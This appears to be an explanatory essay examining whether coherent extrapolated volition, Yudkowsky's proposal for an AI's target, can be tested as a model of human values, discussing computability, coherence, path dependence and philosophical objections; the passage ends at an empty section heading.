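# Can coherent extrapolated volition be tested as a model of human values?

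## What is coherent extrapolated volition, and what is the objection to it?

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposal about what a very powerful artificial intelligence should do on humanity's behalf. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the risks of advanced AI, put it forward in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer and had matured further together, and it would act where those wishes agree. It would not follow a list of moral rules from its programmers or simply carry out people's requests.

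Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition because he distrusted anyone's present moral opinions, including his own. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment for which he wrote, illustrates the concern with a thought experiment in which the ancient Greeks instruct a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. A list of values drawn up today might look as bad to later generations. Yudkowsky wanted a rule that would let humanity's second thoughts count from the start and give the programmers no more say than anyone else.

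CEV rests on claims about what people would want. One objection is that nobody can check such claims, and that more modest models of human choice work better.

### Fred and the two boxes

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A. A friend who knows where the diamond is would not help Fred much by giving him box A. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his *decision*, and uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred may be said to want box B.

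He describes Fred's mistake in four ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A. He will later wish he had chosen differently. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and named box A only because he guessed wrong. And he would have chosen box B if he had known which box held the diamond. The four descriptions agree in this case, so there is no need to choose between them.

A person's extrapolated volition can be far from their present wishes when the question is harder. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred's volition implies for the code of a safe AI. Fred would need more than one missing fact. He would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and today's Fred might not recognise the person he would become. Some of his present wishes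 are still relevant, though. He would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip is.

The AI needs an extrapolation procedure to get from Fred as he is to Fred's volition. This procedure, which Yudkowsky calls the "dynamic", is a rule that turns facts about a person into a statement of what that person would want under better conditions. It takes in a model of Fred's mind, perhaps a complete readout of his brain, along with whatever else the AI knows, and returns a reading of Fred's volition. That reading approximates what would happen if Fred gained new knowledge, sat and thought for a year, or had his opinions develop over fifty years of growing up. Yudkowsky did not specify the procedure. He thought ordinary programming was hopeless for the task and expected that people would have to teach it to a generally intelligent AI.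 He also warned that a process could be called a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" without extrapolating anyone's volition, such as one that pictures Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky gave his definition in what he called poetic terms and then explained it clause by clause.

*Knew more* applies to the case of the boxes, where we correct Fred's false belief and see what he would then ask for. *Thought faster* applies to someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks but who, after another week's thought, would see and prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to cover thinking better, including with a mind that has more neurons.

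*Were more the people we wished we were* is a bigger step. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts other people. This is a rationalisation, and Fred's real motive is that he hates Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at his earlier plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This extrapolation changes Fred's motives in a direction he himself favours, without adding any new fact about Steve.

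The phrase *had grown up farther together* requires the procedure to extrapolate human interaction too, because a person who reached every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently from one who argued and lived with others. Yudkowsky conceded that social interaction is probably intractable to predict, but he thought it no more so than a single person's volition.

Under two further clauses, the AI should act where the extrapolation *converges rather than diverges* and where wishes *cohere rather than interfere*. The first means that if humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI keeps the options open and waits. The second is not a majority vote, because strength and clarity count. A weak, confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. In a remark reproduced in the LessWrong wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated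 Volition*, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" is an instruction to act only on the parts of extrapolated wishes that agree, not a claim that the wishes do agree. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone, extrapolated, might object to being turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings, in which case the AI prevents the first and leaves the second alone. Yudkowsky accepted that the procedure might also find nothing that humanity wants in this sense.

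The last two clauses apply the idea to itself. *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* gives Fred a say in which of his desires count, before the procedure works out what those desires imply. *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted* lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself if people would want that. CEV is therefore a starting point for finding out what arrangement humanity would choose, which might be a constitution, a different kind of AI, or no AI.

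### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three quantities for judging how trustworthy an extrapolated wish is. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

*Spread* is how unpredictable or random an extrapolated wish is. Tomorrow Fred may predictably want a banana, predictably not want one, or have a 30% chance of wanting one. The uncertainty may come from quantum chance, facts nobody knows, or a calculation too demanding to carry out. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain that he wanted it if he didn't.

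*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. Fred's actual decision is at zero distance. At short distance, he would readily agree once someone explained the wish, as with box B. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious in hindsight. Yudkowsky puts the repudiated murder here. At long distance, the present Fred would find the wish incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

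Yudkowsky recommended that people helping other people stay at short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him, because humans extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering with others for their own good. Yudkowsky allowed the AI to go further, but held that spread, muddle and distance should weaken a positive instruction much faster than a warning. For example, an 80% chance that humanity's remote future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons no one alive can follow is a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI must leave the question pending, call a programmer, or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the outcome and could veto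 it.

Within two days of writing his rules about influence, and before publishing them, he decided that they belonged in a description of a pleasant world to live in, and perhaps not in the starting procedure. He left both versions in the essay.

### A description, a standard or a target

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates deciding what an AI should aim at from finding out what humans want. Discussions of CEV often conflate the two, and the term can mean a description of what people want now, a standard for what is good or right, or a target for an AI.

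Yudkowsky made the descriptive claim only in a limited form. He does say that Fred wants box B today, but he explains that a Fred who knew where the diamond is would be so similar to the present Fred that people skip the extrapolation and simply report a want. He describes the Fred who could write an AI's code as a tremendous distance from the present one. He also did not offer volition as a prediction of what Fred will pick, since the example is meant to show that Fred's volition differs from his decision, which is box A. Some critics attribute a stronger view to the idea. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats CEV as the purest expression of the belief that humanity already has a hidden goal, which AI must help people discover. Tarleton's sympathetic restatement, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), also speaks of discovery,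 but there the system discovers which goals people *would*, on reflection, want such machines to have.

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky writes that all he can do is take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, and "call it the right answer". He also insists that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would be under no obligation to bring his opinions into line with it. These remarks are compatible, because the first concerns a person's own ideal reflection and the second concerns a machine's summary of everybody's. Arbital covers the moral theory on a separate page from the AI proposal, *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*. That page explicitly defines what a person means by "right" as whatever the extrapolation of that person's mind, at that moment, would return. Nobody can run the extrapolation, so everyone remains uncertain about the answer. *Societal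 and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects to giving such precedence to an ideal that is unknowable in practice, whether its defenders regard it as a concrete target or as a limit no one can reach.

As a standard, CEV has philosophical predecessors. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, group it with "ideal preference" or "full information" theories of value, and cite Richard Brandt and Peter Railton; Arbital adds John Harsanyi. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from the true preferences they would have if they knew all the relevant facts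 and reasoned as carefully as possible. Well before anyone proposed building a machine around the idea, critics of these theories doubted that a person's fully informed self would be a single, coherent adviser.

Yudkowsky's plainest claim was that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) should be an AI's target. In 2004 he wrote that the AI's initial procedure should implement the CEV of humankind, which Muehlhauser and Helm describe as a plan for the world's first self-improving AI. He later stopped proposing CEV for the first such AI. According to Arbital, CEV is only for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an extremely advanced AI with a complicated goal. It might suit a project's second AI, after a first one that performs limited tasks. The reasons are practical: an open-ended, autonomous mission is harder to make safe, the goal refers to itself, and even a phrase such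 as "know more" is complicated and loaded with values, so the AI would first have to learn what its makers mean. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky calls the approach "unworkable" for a first attempt because both the data and the learning method it needs are far out of reach.

Yudkowsky still holds CEV as an ideal. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares present it as "our own stab" at the question of whose values an AI should serve. But on the supplement's page about that question, *Aligned to whom?*, they also call the topic mostly a distraction while nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goal.

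### A notation for choices under better conditions

P(choice | i, c) is the probability that a person makes a certain choice, given information *i* and cognitive limits *c* (the bounds on their attention, memory, time and reasoning). If i₀ is what Fred knows today and c₀ is his ordinary limits, then P(box B | i₀, c₀) is low, because Fred guesses box A. If he learns just one more fact, *d*, that the diamond is in box B, then P(box B | i₀ + d, c₀) is close to 1.

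CEV concerns the case where *i* is very large and *c* is relaxed. In Arbital's version, people know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments. Observed behaviour has small *i* and ordinary *c*. In an intermediate case, *i* grows slightly and *c* stays the same. For example, a voter reads one accurate page about a tax proposal on the way to the polling station but is still as busy and forgetful as before.

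In these terms, spread is high when the probability stays well away from both 0 and 1 even under the idealised conditions. The notation captures *knew more* and *thought faster* for one person at a time, but other parts of CEV fit it less well. Turning down Fred's hatred of Steve changes his motives, and growing up farther together changes his company, but neither gives him more information or loosens his cognitive limits. The notation also leaves out the step that combines many people's wishes into one result.

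### The objection

The objection runs as follows.

1. The ideal is not computable. No program takes the facts about people and always stops with the right answer about what they would want under CEV's conditions.
2. CEV gives no correct prediction of what people choose when they learn a little more and their cognitive limits stay ordinary.
3. Counterfactual models of preference do better on both counts. These are models that give P(choice | i, c) for stated information and stated limits; a computer can run them, and they predict such choices.

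Conclusion: CEV fails as a testable model of human values, and counterfactual models of preference should take its place.

The argument has no standard statement or single author, but published sources raise concerns similar to premise 1, the premise about computation. Muehlhauser and Helm, who favour value extrapolation, list its computational tractability among the open questions. This concern is weaker than premise 1, because a program could solve an intractable problem in principle, but the time or memory required would grow too fast to be practical. Arbital also says that people lack the computing power to complete the extrapolation, but that it is the sort of thing one could potentially compute.

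The closest published complaint about testing is in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), which argues that CEV requires solving the whole extrapolation problem before anyone can say what counts as correct. People can check accuracy and competence against outside facts today, but not CEV's output. The paper proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules for an AI, whatever else it pursues, but this is not a model of choice. The premises about small gains in information and about rival models have no established source in writing on CEV.

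"No correct prediction" in premise 2 could mean that CEV predicts the wrong choice or that it predicts nothing at all about such cases, and each reading needs different evidence. The conclusion is about CEV as a *model* of human values, which means treating it as a description, and Yudkowsky's own claim was narrowest there. To count against CEV as a standard or as a target, the argument needs another premise connecting success in predicting choices with success in capturing what people value.

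## Can the extrapolation be computed?

Someone who calls CEV "not computable" may have any of four complaints in mind:

- The extrapolation procedure is *unspecified*. Nobody has written down exactly which facts about Fred go in and what happens to them, so there is nothing yet for a computer to run.
- The answer is *uncomputable*, as premise 1 claims. The procedure is exact, but no program gets the right answer in every case and always stops, even with unlimited time and memory.
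- The answer is *intractable*. A program would get there, but at a cost in time or memory that nobody could pay.
- The answer is *unpredictable*. Each step is easy to compute, but tiny differences in Fred's brain or surroundings grow into large differences in what he ends up wanting, and nobody can measure him finely enough.

Weather forecasting has the last problem. A computer can run the equations, but small measurement errors eventually ruin the forecast. Better measurements help, and so does asking a less specific question, such as whether next July will be warmer than next January. A faster computer may help with an intractable problem, but an uncomputable one has to be replaced with a different question.

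Yudkowsky left his procedure unspecified and conceded in 2004 that the problems he was still working on might turn out to be "impossible or ill-defined". Later definitions often leave the same gap. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as how good the writer would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection", but does not specify that process. A missing definition does not prove premise 1, however. Uncomputability can only be proved for a precisely defined problem, so anyone who wants to prove the premise must first choose a version of CEV.

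### A reasoner whose last word no program can find

The standard example of an uncomputable question is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program. Suppose such a tester existed. Someone could then write a program that passes its own code to the tester, stops if the tester outputs "it runs forever", and runs forever if the tester outputs "it stops". Either output would be wrong, so no such tester can exist.

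Now take any program *p*, and imagine that Fred has unlimited time and faces the same yes-or-no question every day. Each day he runs *p* for one more step. He says "yes" for as long as *p* is still running, and "no" ever after once it halts. If a(t) is his answer on day *t*, then

a(t) = "yes" if *p* has not halted within *t* steps, and "no" if it has.

Fred changes his mind at most once, so he always has a final verdict. The verdict is computable in the limit, because a program could repeat whatever Fred says each day, and from some day onwards it would always be right. But as long as Fred says "yes", an onlooker cannot tell whether that is his final verdict or whether *p* will halt later and he will change his mind.

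Suppose a program E could read the description of any reasoner and always stop with that reasoner's final verdict. To learn whether *p* halts, we would write a description of the Fred who is watching *p*, which is a mechanical task, and give it to E. An output of "no" would mean that *p* halts, and "yes" would mean that it never does. E would solve the halting problem, so E cannot exist.

The same problem can arise for reasoners less artificial than one who bases his moral opinions on whether a program halts. Suppose Fred accepts a set of moral principles, written in formal logic, until he finds a contradiction in them. He works through every possible derivation, shortest first. He will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, and otherwise he will search forever. There is no general method for determining in advance which will happen.

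CEV is also supposed to act only where the extrapolation converges, which makes the problem harder. Some reasoners, given unlimited time, would never stop changing their minds and so would have no final verdict. No program can distinguish them from the reasoners who settle, even if it can revise its guesses and only has to be right eventually.

### Where the proof does not apply

Simulating a particular brain for a fixed time is computable in principle. If a program represents Fred and his surroundings with finitely many digits and simulates fifty years in small steps, it will finish, because there are finitely many steps. If chance plays a part, the program can calculate the probability of each outcome instead. Yudkowsky's examples, a year of thought or fifty years of growing up, have a fixed time limit like this. Arbital's version has no such limit, because people consider all the arguments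 and the list of possible arguments is endless.

The proof is also about a general method, not any single person's answer. If Fred has a final verdict on one yes-or-no question, then a very short program gives it, either one that prints "yes" or one that prints "no". The answer is therefore computable in the technical sense, though we may have no idea which program is correct. The difficulty returns if we want Fred's answers to an endless list of questions. A Fred with unlimited time could accept any program *p* as his question, and then no single program would give all his final answers.

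We could avoid uncomputability by stopping Fred after N steps, but his answer would then depend on N, since *p* might halt at step N + 1 and turn his "yes" into a "no". The limit also doesn't make his answer quick to compute, because no general method can find out what a program does within N steps much faster than running it for N steps. To skip the simulation, we would need some fact about people that makes them easier to predict than an arbitrary program.

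So premise 1 is true of a general method that puts no limit on time, memory or arguments, but false of a fifty-year simulation with a definite start and end. The objection applies only to the first kind of idealisation, and CEV's defenders can choose the second.

Yudkowsky left one loop in his proposal. The AI would predict what people will value in the future, but its own output would be one of the main influences on that future. He was "still pondering" how to order the steps to avoid an infinite recursion. A similar loop arises in Turing's contrary program, and when a person hears a prediction of his choice and does the opposite. The AI could break the loop by extrapolating people in an imaginary world where it does not act, but those people would live different lives from the people it actually affects.

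### Two attempts to write the mathematics

*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) precisely defines a view related to CEV. Preference utilitarianism holds that the best world is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, added together. The paper uses cellular automata, which are toy universes made of cells. Each cell is in one of a few states, and a fixed rule determines the next state of the whole universe from the current one. No part of such a universe is labeled an "agent", so the theory has to specify which patterns of cells have preferences and what those preferences are.

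He treats a goal as a hypothesis about why a pattern is there. Let *u* be a utility function, which gives a number to every possible history of the universe, and let *s* be a pattern of cells at a particular time. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a hypothesis on evidence, gives

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).

Here P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise *u* would have picked the pattern *s*. P(u) is the plausibility of the goal before anyone looks at the pattern. For P(u), Oesterheld suggests Solomonoff's prior, which gives less weight to goals that take longer computer programs to describe. The welfare of a pattern is the average of *u* over all possible goals, weighted by P(u | s), and the value of a history is the total welfare of every pattern at every moment. Oesterheld hopes that, for a meaningless pattern, most of the weight will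 fall on goals that rank all histories equally, so that the pattern makes no difference to the comparison.

Oesterheld calls his formula "incomputable in theory and practice". The sums run over infinitely many possibilities, and Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable because nobody can find the shortest program for everything without knowing which programs halt. In some cases the total may be infinite or depend on the order of the terms. Applying the formula to the real world would also require information about every particle.

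The theory is hard to check because its formula is uncomputable. Oesterheld worried that trivial patterns with trivial goals might dominate the comparison between histories, which would be a good reason to revise or abandon the formula, but he could not run it to find out. This is evidence for the wider objection about testing, although the formula does not extrapolate anyone's goals. It only infers goals from patterns as they are, and that step is already uncomputable. A version of CEV with a more modest method of inference could avoid this particular problem.

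*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) came closer to CEV. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a way to find its goal instead of stating the goal. Christiano thought his version was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

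His definition starts with a mathematical model of one human brain, which a brute-force search finds by fitting models to brain-imaging data. It places the modeled person in an imaginary environment with a computer that has unlimited time and memory. The person might first build a pleasant place to live and create a community of simulated colleagues. They then spend as long as they like working out what should be done, and report an evaluation, U. The real AI tries to maximize U.

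The halting problem arises here because it is unclear what U would be if the person accidentally started a program that never stops. In the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his post presenting the idea on the forum LessWrong, Christiano suggested a partial safeguard that would interrupt ordinary commands after, say, a million years. He rejected a strict limit for everything because he wanted the person to be free to run calculations of any length, and he thought a complete safeguard would run into unresolvable problems of self-reference. A commenter proposed keeping the limit and adding a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers in one step whether a program will stop. The person could then avoid endless loops, but U would depend on a device that no real computer can imitate.

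Christiano expected the AI to reason about what U is likely to be rather than calculate it, much as we can guess that the person would object to torture without simulating centuries of their thought. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly.

One commenter on the LessWrong post showed that this kind of reasoning can fail even when the definition is exact. Suppose the definition contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain-imaging data, a short code that anyone can calculate from the data but nobody can feasibly turn back into it. The definition then specifies a search through all possible data until something matches the code. U is the same quantity as before, but an AI can no longer learn anything about the person from the definition. Christiano replied that an AI could use the models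 people already have of one another, or ask them. The commenter doubted that asking would work, since people cannot say formally what "torture" means. If the AI relies on people, its estimate of U depends on ordinary human guesses about what an idealised person would conclude.

At least one later scheme, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), attempts something similar. Leake and Persson set out its mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* and believed that most of the critical details were in place. They did the work at Orthogonal, whose index, *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*, lists posts that treat the scheme as an implementation of CEV. Some specification therefore now exists, but even an exact formula needs a separate argument that it captures what Yudkowsky meant.

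### The cost of finding coherence

Limiting time and memory can make an answer computable but still impractical to compute. CEV acts where wishes "cohere", but Yudkowsky gave no formula for coherence. In 1998, the philosopher Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt gave one for the coherence of a single set of beliefs or commitments, treating it as a constraint satisfaction problem.

Suppose Fred has a list of beliefs, wishes and principles. Some pairs belong together, so he should accept both or reject both. Other pairs conflict, so he should accept one and reject the other. Each constraint has a weight. The most coherent version of Fred accepts some items and rejects the rest so that the constraints he satisfies have the greatest total weight.

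A list of 300 items can be divided in 2^300 ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the best division is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems where nobody has found one. Their proof uses the case in which all the pairs conflict, where the task is to split a network into two groups with as much weight as possible on the links between them. This is the maximum cut problem, which computer scientists had already shown to be NP-hard.

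This result concerns the worst case. Real people's commitments may have a structure that makes them much easier to sort, and one approximation method is guaranteed to average about 88% of the best possible score. But a high score can still come with the wrong answer. If Fred's best division scores 100 and has him put his family first, while another scores 99 and has him treat strangers equally, an approximation accurate to within 1% could return either. In the basic version of the problem, Fred could even swap everything he accepts with everything he rejects and keep the same score, so something outside the formula has to tie one side to what he actually believes.

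CEV also has to find agreement among billions of people, and Yudkowsky did not define that agreement in Thagard and Verbeurgt's way. Their theorem shows that computing coherence, under one natural definition, is intractable in general, but it does not establish how much computation CEV would require. Other arguments hold that no one could prove mathematically that an AI is aligned. These concern checking a machine against a goal and leave open how hard it is to work out the goal.

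### Predicting the poll instead of the person

Yudkowsky agreed that no amount of computing power would make it possible to simulate people perfectly. Quantum events alone would make copies of the same person diverge, and copies that had each learned to write an AI would probably write different ones. He also accepted that a bird chirping at the programmers' window might change humanity's future. So he asked only for the features of the outcome that an AI could predict with fairly high confidence. In his example, an approximate extrapolation gives 99% confidence that a perfect one would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. That might be enough to design a better procedure, or to provide what he called emergency first aid.

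This is a good reply to premise 1, which requires a program that is always right, because Yudkowsky wanted one that is usually right about a rough figure. The reply also helps with unpredictability, because independent accidents cancel out in a large population. Suppose each of eight billion people has an 80% chance of ending up in favour, independently of the others. The share in favour would typically differ from 80% by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, so the AI could predict it accurately even if it could not reliably predict any one person's result.

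But CEV does not extrapolate people independently. They are supposed to have "grown up farther together", so they would read the same books, argue with one another and follow the same leaders. Suppose one influential argument has an even chance of catching on, and support for a proposition ends up at 85% if it does and 75% if it does not. The average is still 80%, but the result never falls between 78% and 82%. Adding more people does not narrow the spread, because the same accident affects all of them. Yudkowsky's range is plausible only for propositions that do not depend much on such shared accidents. He guessed that extrapolated wishes would be more likely to agree where the need was more obvious, and he admitted that enough spread would rule out CEV as a solution.

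Yudkowsky mentioned another source of error. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person, with interests of its own, so the AI might have to use simpler models. He worried that this restriction could create systematic biases, and no amount of averaging would remove a bias shared by every model.

### Extrapolating only a little way

Other defenders would relax people's cognitive limits only modestly. They might ask what Fred would want if he were twice as clever, thought ten times as long and had ten times as much information. His wishes might change in a fairly steady direction that far, even if unlimited reflection would produce no stable answer. On this view, CEV provides a direction, and the AI should stop extrapolating while that direction is still clear.

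With a fixed limit on the extrapolation, the halting argument no longer applies. The extrapolation also needs less computation, though perhaps still too much, and small causes have less time to grow. But somebody has to choose the limit and explain why the result of ten times as much thought should have authority when a hundred times as much might reverse it. If the bounded answer is an approximation to the unbounded one, it could be completely wrong, as it is for the Fred whose program halts one step after the limit. A defender could reply that CEV ought to mean the bounded answer, so there is no further ideal to approximate. The proposal would then be exact and computable, but its defenders could no longer tell Fred that the answer is what he would want after hearing all the arguments.

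### Measuring the error of an approximation

Both replies depend on approximations, and an approximation is useful as a model only if we can find out how far off it is. Sometimes we can do this without knowing the exact answer. Nobody will count the primes below 2^(2^100), but mathematicians have a simple formula that estimates their number, and they have proved that its relative error is extremely small at that size. The method that reaches about 88% of the best coherence score is also backed by a proof. Both proofs rely on the mathematical structure of the problem, and nobody has a comparable theorem about what people would want after fifty more years of growing up together.

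Engineers who have no such theorem often rerun a simulation in more detail and check whether the result still changes. This works when they have reason to think the error shrinks steadily. It fails for the Fred who watches *p*. He might say "yes" on each of the first billion days and "no" on the next, and no rule can always determine when he has been consistent for long enough, because such a rule would solve the halting problem. Watching him can confirm a forecast that his final verdict is "no", but never a forecast of "yes".

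Yudkowsky's range of 78% to 82% cannot be checked against outcomes, because the perfect extrapolation it refers to never takes place. By contrast, if a weather forecaster gives a hundred ranges with 99% confidence each, about one should miss, and ten misses would show that she was overconfident. Yudkowsky wanted to set up the question so that approximating the answer would be "a question of simple fact", but even if there is such a fact, nobody can observe it and compare it with his range.

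He did plan for some failures to be detectable. He expected the attempt to fail early and harmlessly if the AI could not predict human moral judgements at all. But an AI that predicts today's judgements well could still extrapolate them badly, and it would not fail in this early, visible way.

The more modest proposal is easier to test because experimenters can give real people some of the extra time and information and check whether the forecast was right, whereas they cannot yet make anyone twice as clever. If forecasts proved accurate over ten extra weeks of thought, that would be a reason to trust a forecast about twenty weeks, but a much weaker reason to trust one about fifty years.

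## Would different ways of extrapolating reach the same answer?

A forecast of Fred's volition can be right or wrong only if there is a fact about what he would want under CEV's conditions. There may be no single fact, because there are many ways to give Fred more knowledge and time to think, and they may lead him to want different things.

The notation P(choice | i, c) makes this problem easy to miss because it treats information as a collection, which Fred cannot take in all at once. He reads one book before another, and he hears some arguments from people he likes and others from people he doesn't. If *r* is the route by which the information reaches him, the full expression is P(choice | i, c, r). Path dependence means that his choice still depends on *r* when *i* and *c* stay the same.

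More computing power would not remove path dependence. An urn model shows why. The urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. We draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat forever. Early draws change the odds of later ones, much as accepting an argument early on might make Fred more receptive to similar arguments. Mathematicians have proved that the share of red balls settles with probability 1, and that it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. A simulation of a million urns would therefore produce stable shares spread evenly over the whole range, with only about 4% of them between 78% and 82%, the range in Yudkowsky's example. Running the simulation for longer would make each urn's share steadier, but the shares would still differ from one another. Similarly, Fred's verdict could be computable in the limit on every route and still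 differ between routes.

A defender of CEV might treat this as ordinary spread and report that Fred ends up in favour on, say, 60% of routes, but that figure depends on how much weight each route gets. We can get probabilities for the quantum events in Fred's brain from physics, but we have no comparable source for how often an imaginary Fred should read Kant before Hume, so whoever designs the procedure has to decide.

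### The same facts in different forms

J. David Velleman raised a version of this problem in 1988, before CEV existed, when he objected to Brandt's test of repeated and vivid exposure to the facts. He argued that we can represent the same facts in many ways, and that what we want may depend on which way we use. Suppose Fred is deciding whether to leave his job to look after his father. He could study a table of hours and costs, watch a film about other carers, or read one carer's diary. All three might be accurate, yet the film might make him willing to leave while the table puts him off. We can't determine which to use just by asking for a "vivid" presentation. If we show him all three, we still have to choose the order and the amount of each.

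The same difficulty arises in Arbital's example of a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help is to work out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. Arbital acknowledges that the answer might vary wildly depending on how we explain this to them. In that case, it falls back on simpler options, such as offering all three toppings at once or giving the person whichever they would enjoy most. These options make sense for pizza, but using them means giving up on the extrapolation.

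Full-information theories ask Fred to compare the lives open to him. David Sobel objected in 1994 that a description of each life is often not enough, because Fred would have to know what it is like from the inside. Fred might live them one after another, but some lives can only be experienced by someone who hasn't lived the others. Nobody can remember twenty years in a city and also experience the life of an Amish farmer who has never known the alternatives. Fred could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But he would then be judging just after receiving all those memories at once, and we have no particular reason to trust that judgment.

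Connie Rosati added in 1995 that appreciating a life takes a certain personality as well as information. A solitary, contemplative person and a restless, sociable one may each be unable to feel the appeal of the other's life. To appreciate both, Fred would need traits that do not fit together in one person. If we change him until he can, the resulting opinion may no longer count as Fred's.

An AI carrying out CEV could partly avoid Sobel and Rosati's objection, because it would not have to fit knowledge of every life into one human mind. It could model many versions of Fred, each with a good understanding of one life, and compare their reports. It would then need a rule for weighing a monk's report against a politician's, and different rules could favour different lives.

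### Choosing a procedure

In a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith extends these worries to any theory on which things are valuable for a person *because* an idealised version of that person would value them. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose instruction to maximise paperclips is written in a particular part of its code. We could make the robot cleverer and better informed, and check that the instruction had not changed. People's values are not written down in any such place. The idealisation has to turn a tangle of habits, feelings and principles into a consistent set of values, so we cannot identify good procedures by checking that they leave Fred's values unchanged. We also cannot judge procedures by their record of finding the right answer, as we judge someone who tells us the time in David Enoch's example.

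One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. His own view does not settle whether his idealised self should read it, because he would call the book brainwashing before reading it and say afterwards that it had opened his eyes.

If we ignored Fred's opinions and required only that he have full information, we would correct his factual mistakes, but we would not tell him how to resolve a conflict between loyalty and fairness or specify the order in which he learns things.

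We might instead follow Fred's present opinions about how he ought to reflect. Yudkowsky leans this way when he asks for volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". But Fred may be torn about how to reflect, as he is about other things, and he may be wrong. Some people would choose a process that protects their current beliefs from challenge.

Or we might ask what Fred would say about reflection after he has gone through the ideal process. This is circular, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. It also rules out very little, since someone who has been brainwashed into loving paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing.

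Carlsmith still thinks idealised selves can be useful advisers, but he thinks a person has to choose which of them to listen to, and that this choice partly creates the person's values. If Carlsmith is right, then on some questions Fred has no extrapolated volition for an AI to discover until Fred makes that choice.

### When many starting points lead to a few end points

In a 2013 LessWrong post, *Mahatma Armstrong*, Stuart Armstrong describes how his own values might go wrong through a series of steps that each seem reasonable. He begins by wanting to be more altruistic. The next version of him values all humans equally and cares more about animals. Later versions decide it is arbitrary to care only about sentient creatures, then only about living things, and extend their concern to every object. The seventh version notices that animals destroy valuable rocks, and decides to destroy all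 life to leave everything else undisturbed. Armstrong sees no reason to defer to this last version merely because it developed from him, and points out that torture could probably also make him accept any values.

In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky imagined showing the story to a young AI as an example of how CEV should not work. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it. In another commenter's continuation, the human is not clever enough to answer and asks the AI for an upgrade, and the AI asks for a rule for distinguishing safe upgrades from unsafe ones.

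Armstrong also suggested counting the end points. If people start with very different values and the procedure brings them all to a handful of conclusions, the result may depend more on the procedure than on their initial values. He gave the example of ten trillion moral starting points and a thousand end points, and called such a process "clearly flawed". A commenter disagreed, because many good search methods have endless different starting points and only a few end points.

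The commenter is right that a small number of end points proves little by itself. People may reach the same answer because they correct their mistakes, as pupils do when they start a long division with different guesses, or because the procedure discards information, as rounding ages to the nearest fifty does. A better check is to keep the same people and change the procedure. If the end points change, Armstrong's suspicion is well founded. If several independently designed procedures lead to the same few end points, that would be evidence of something the people have in common, though all the procedures could still share a bias.

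### Experiments on the order of moral questions

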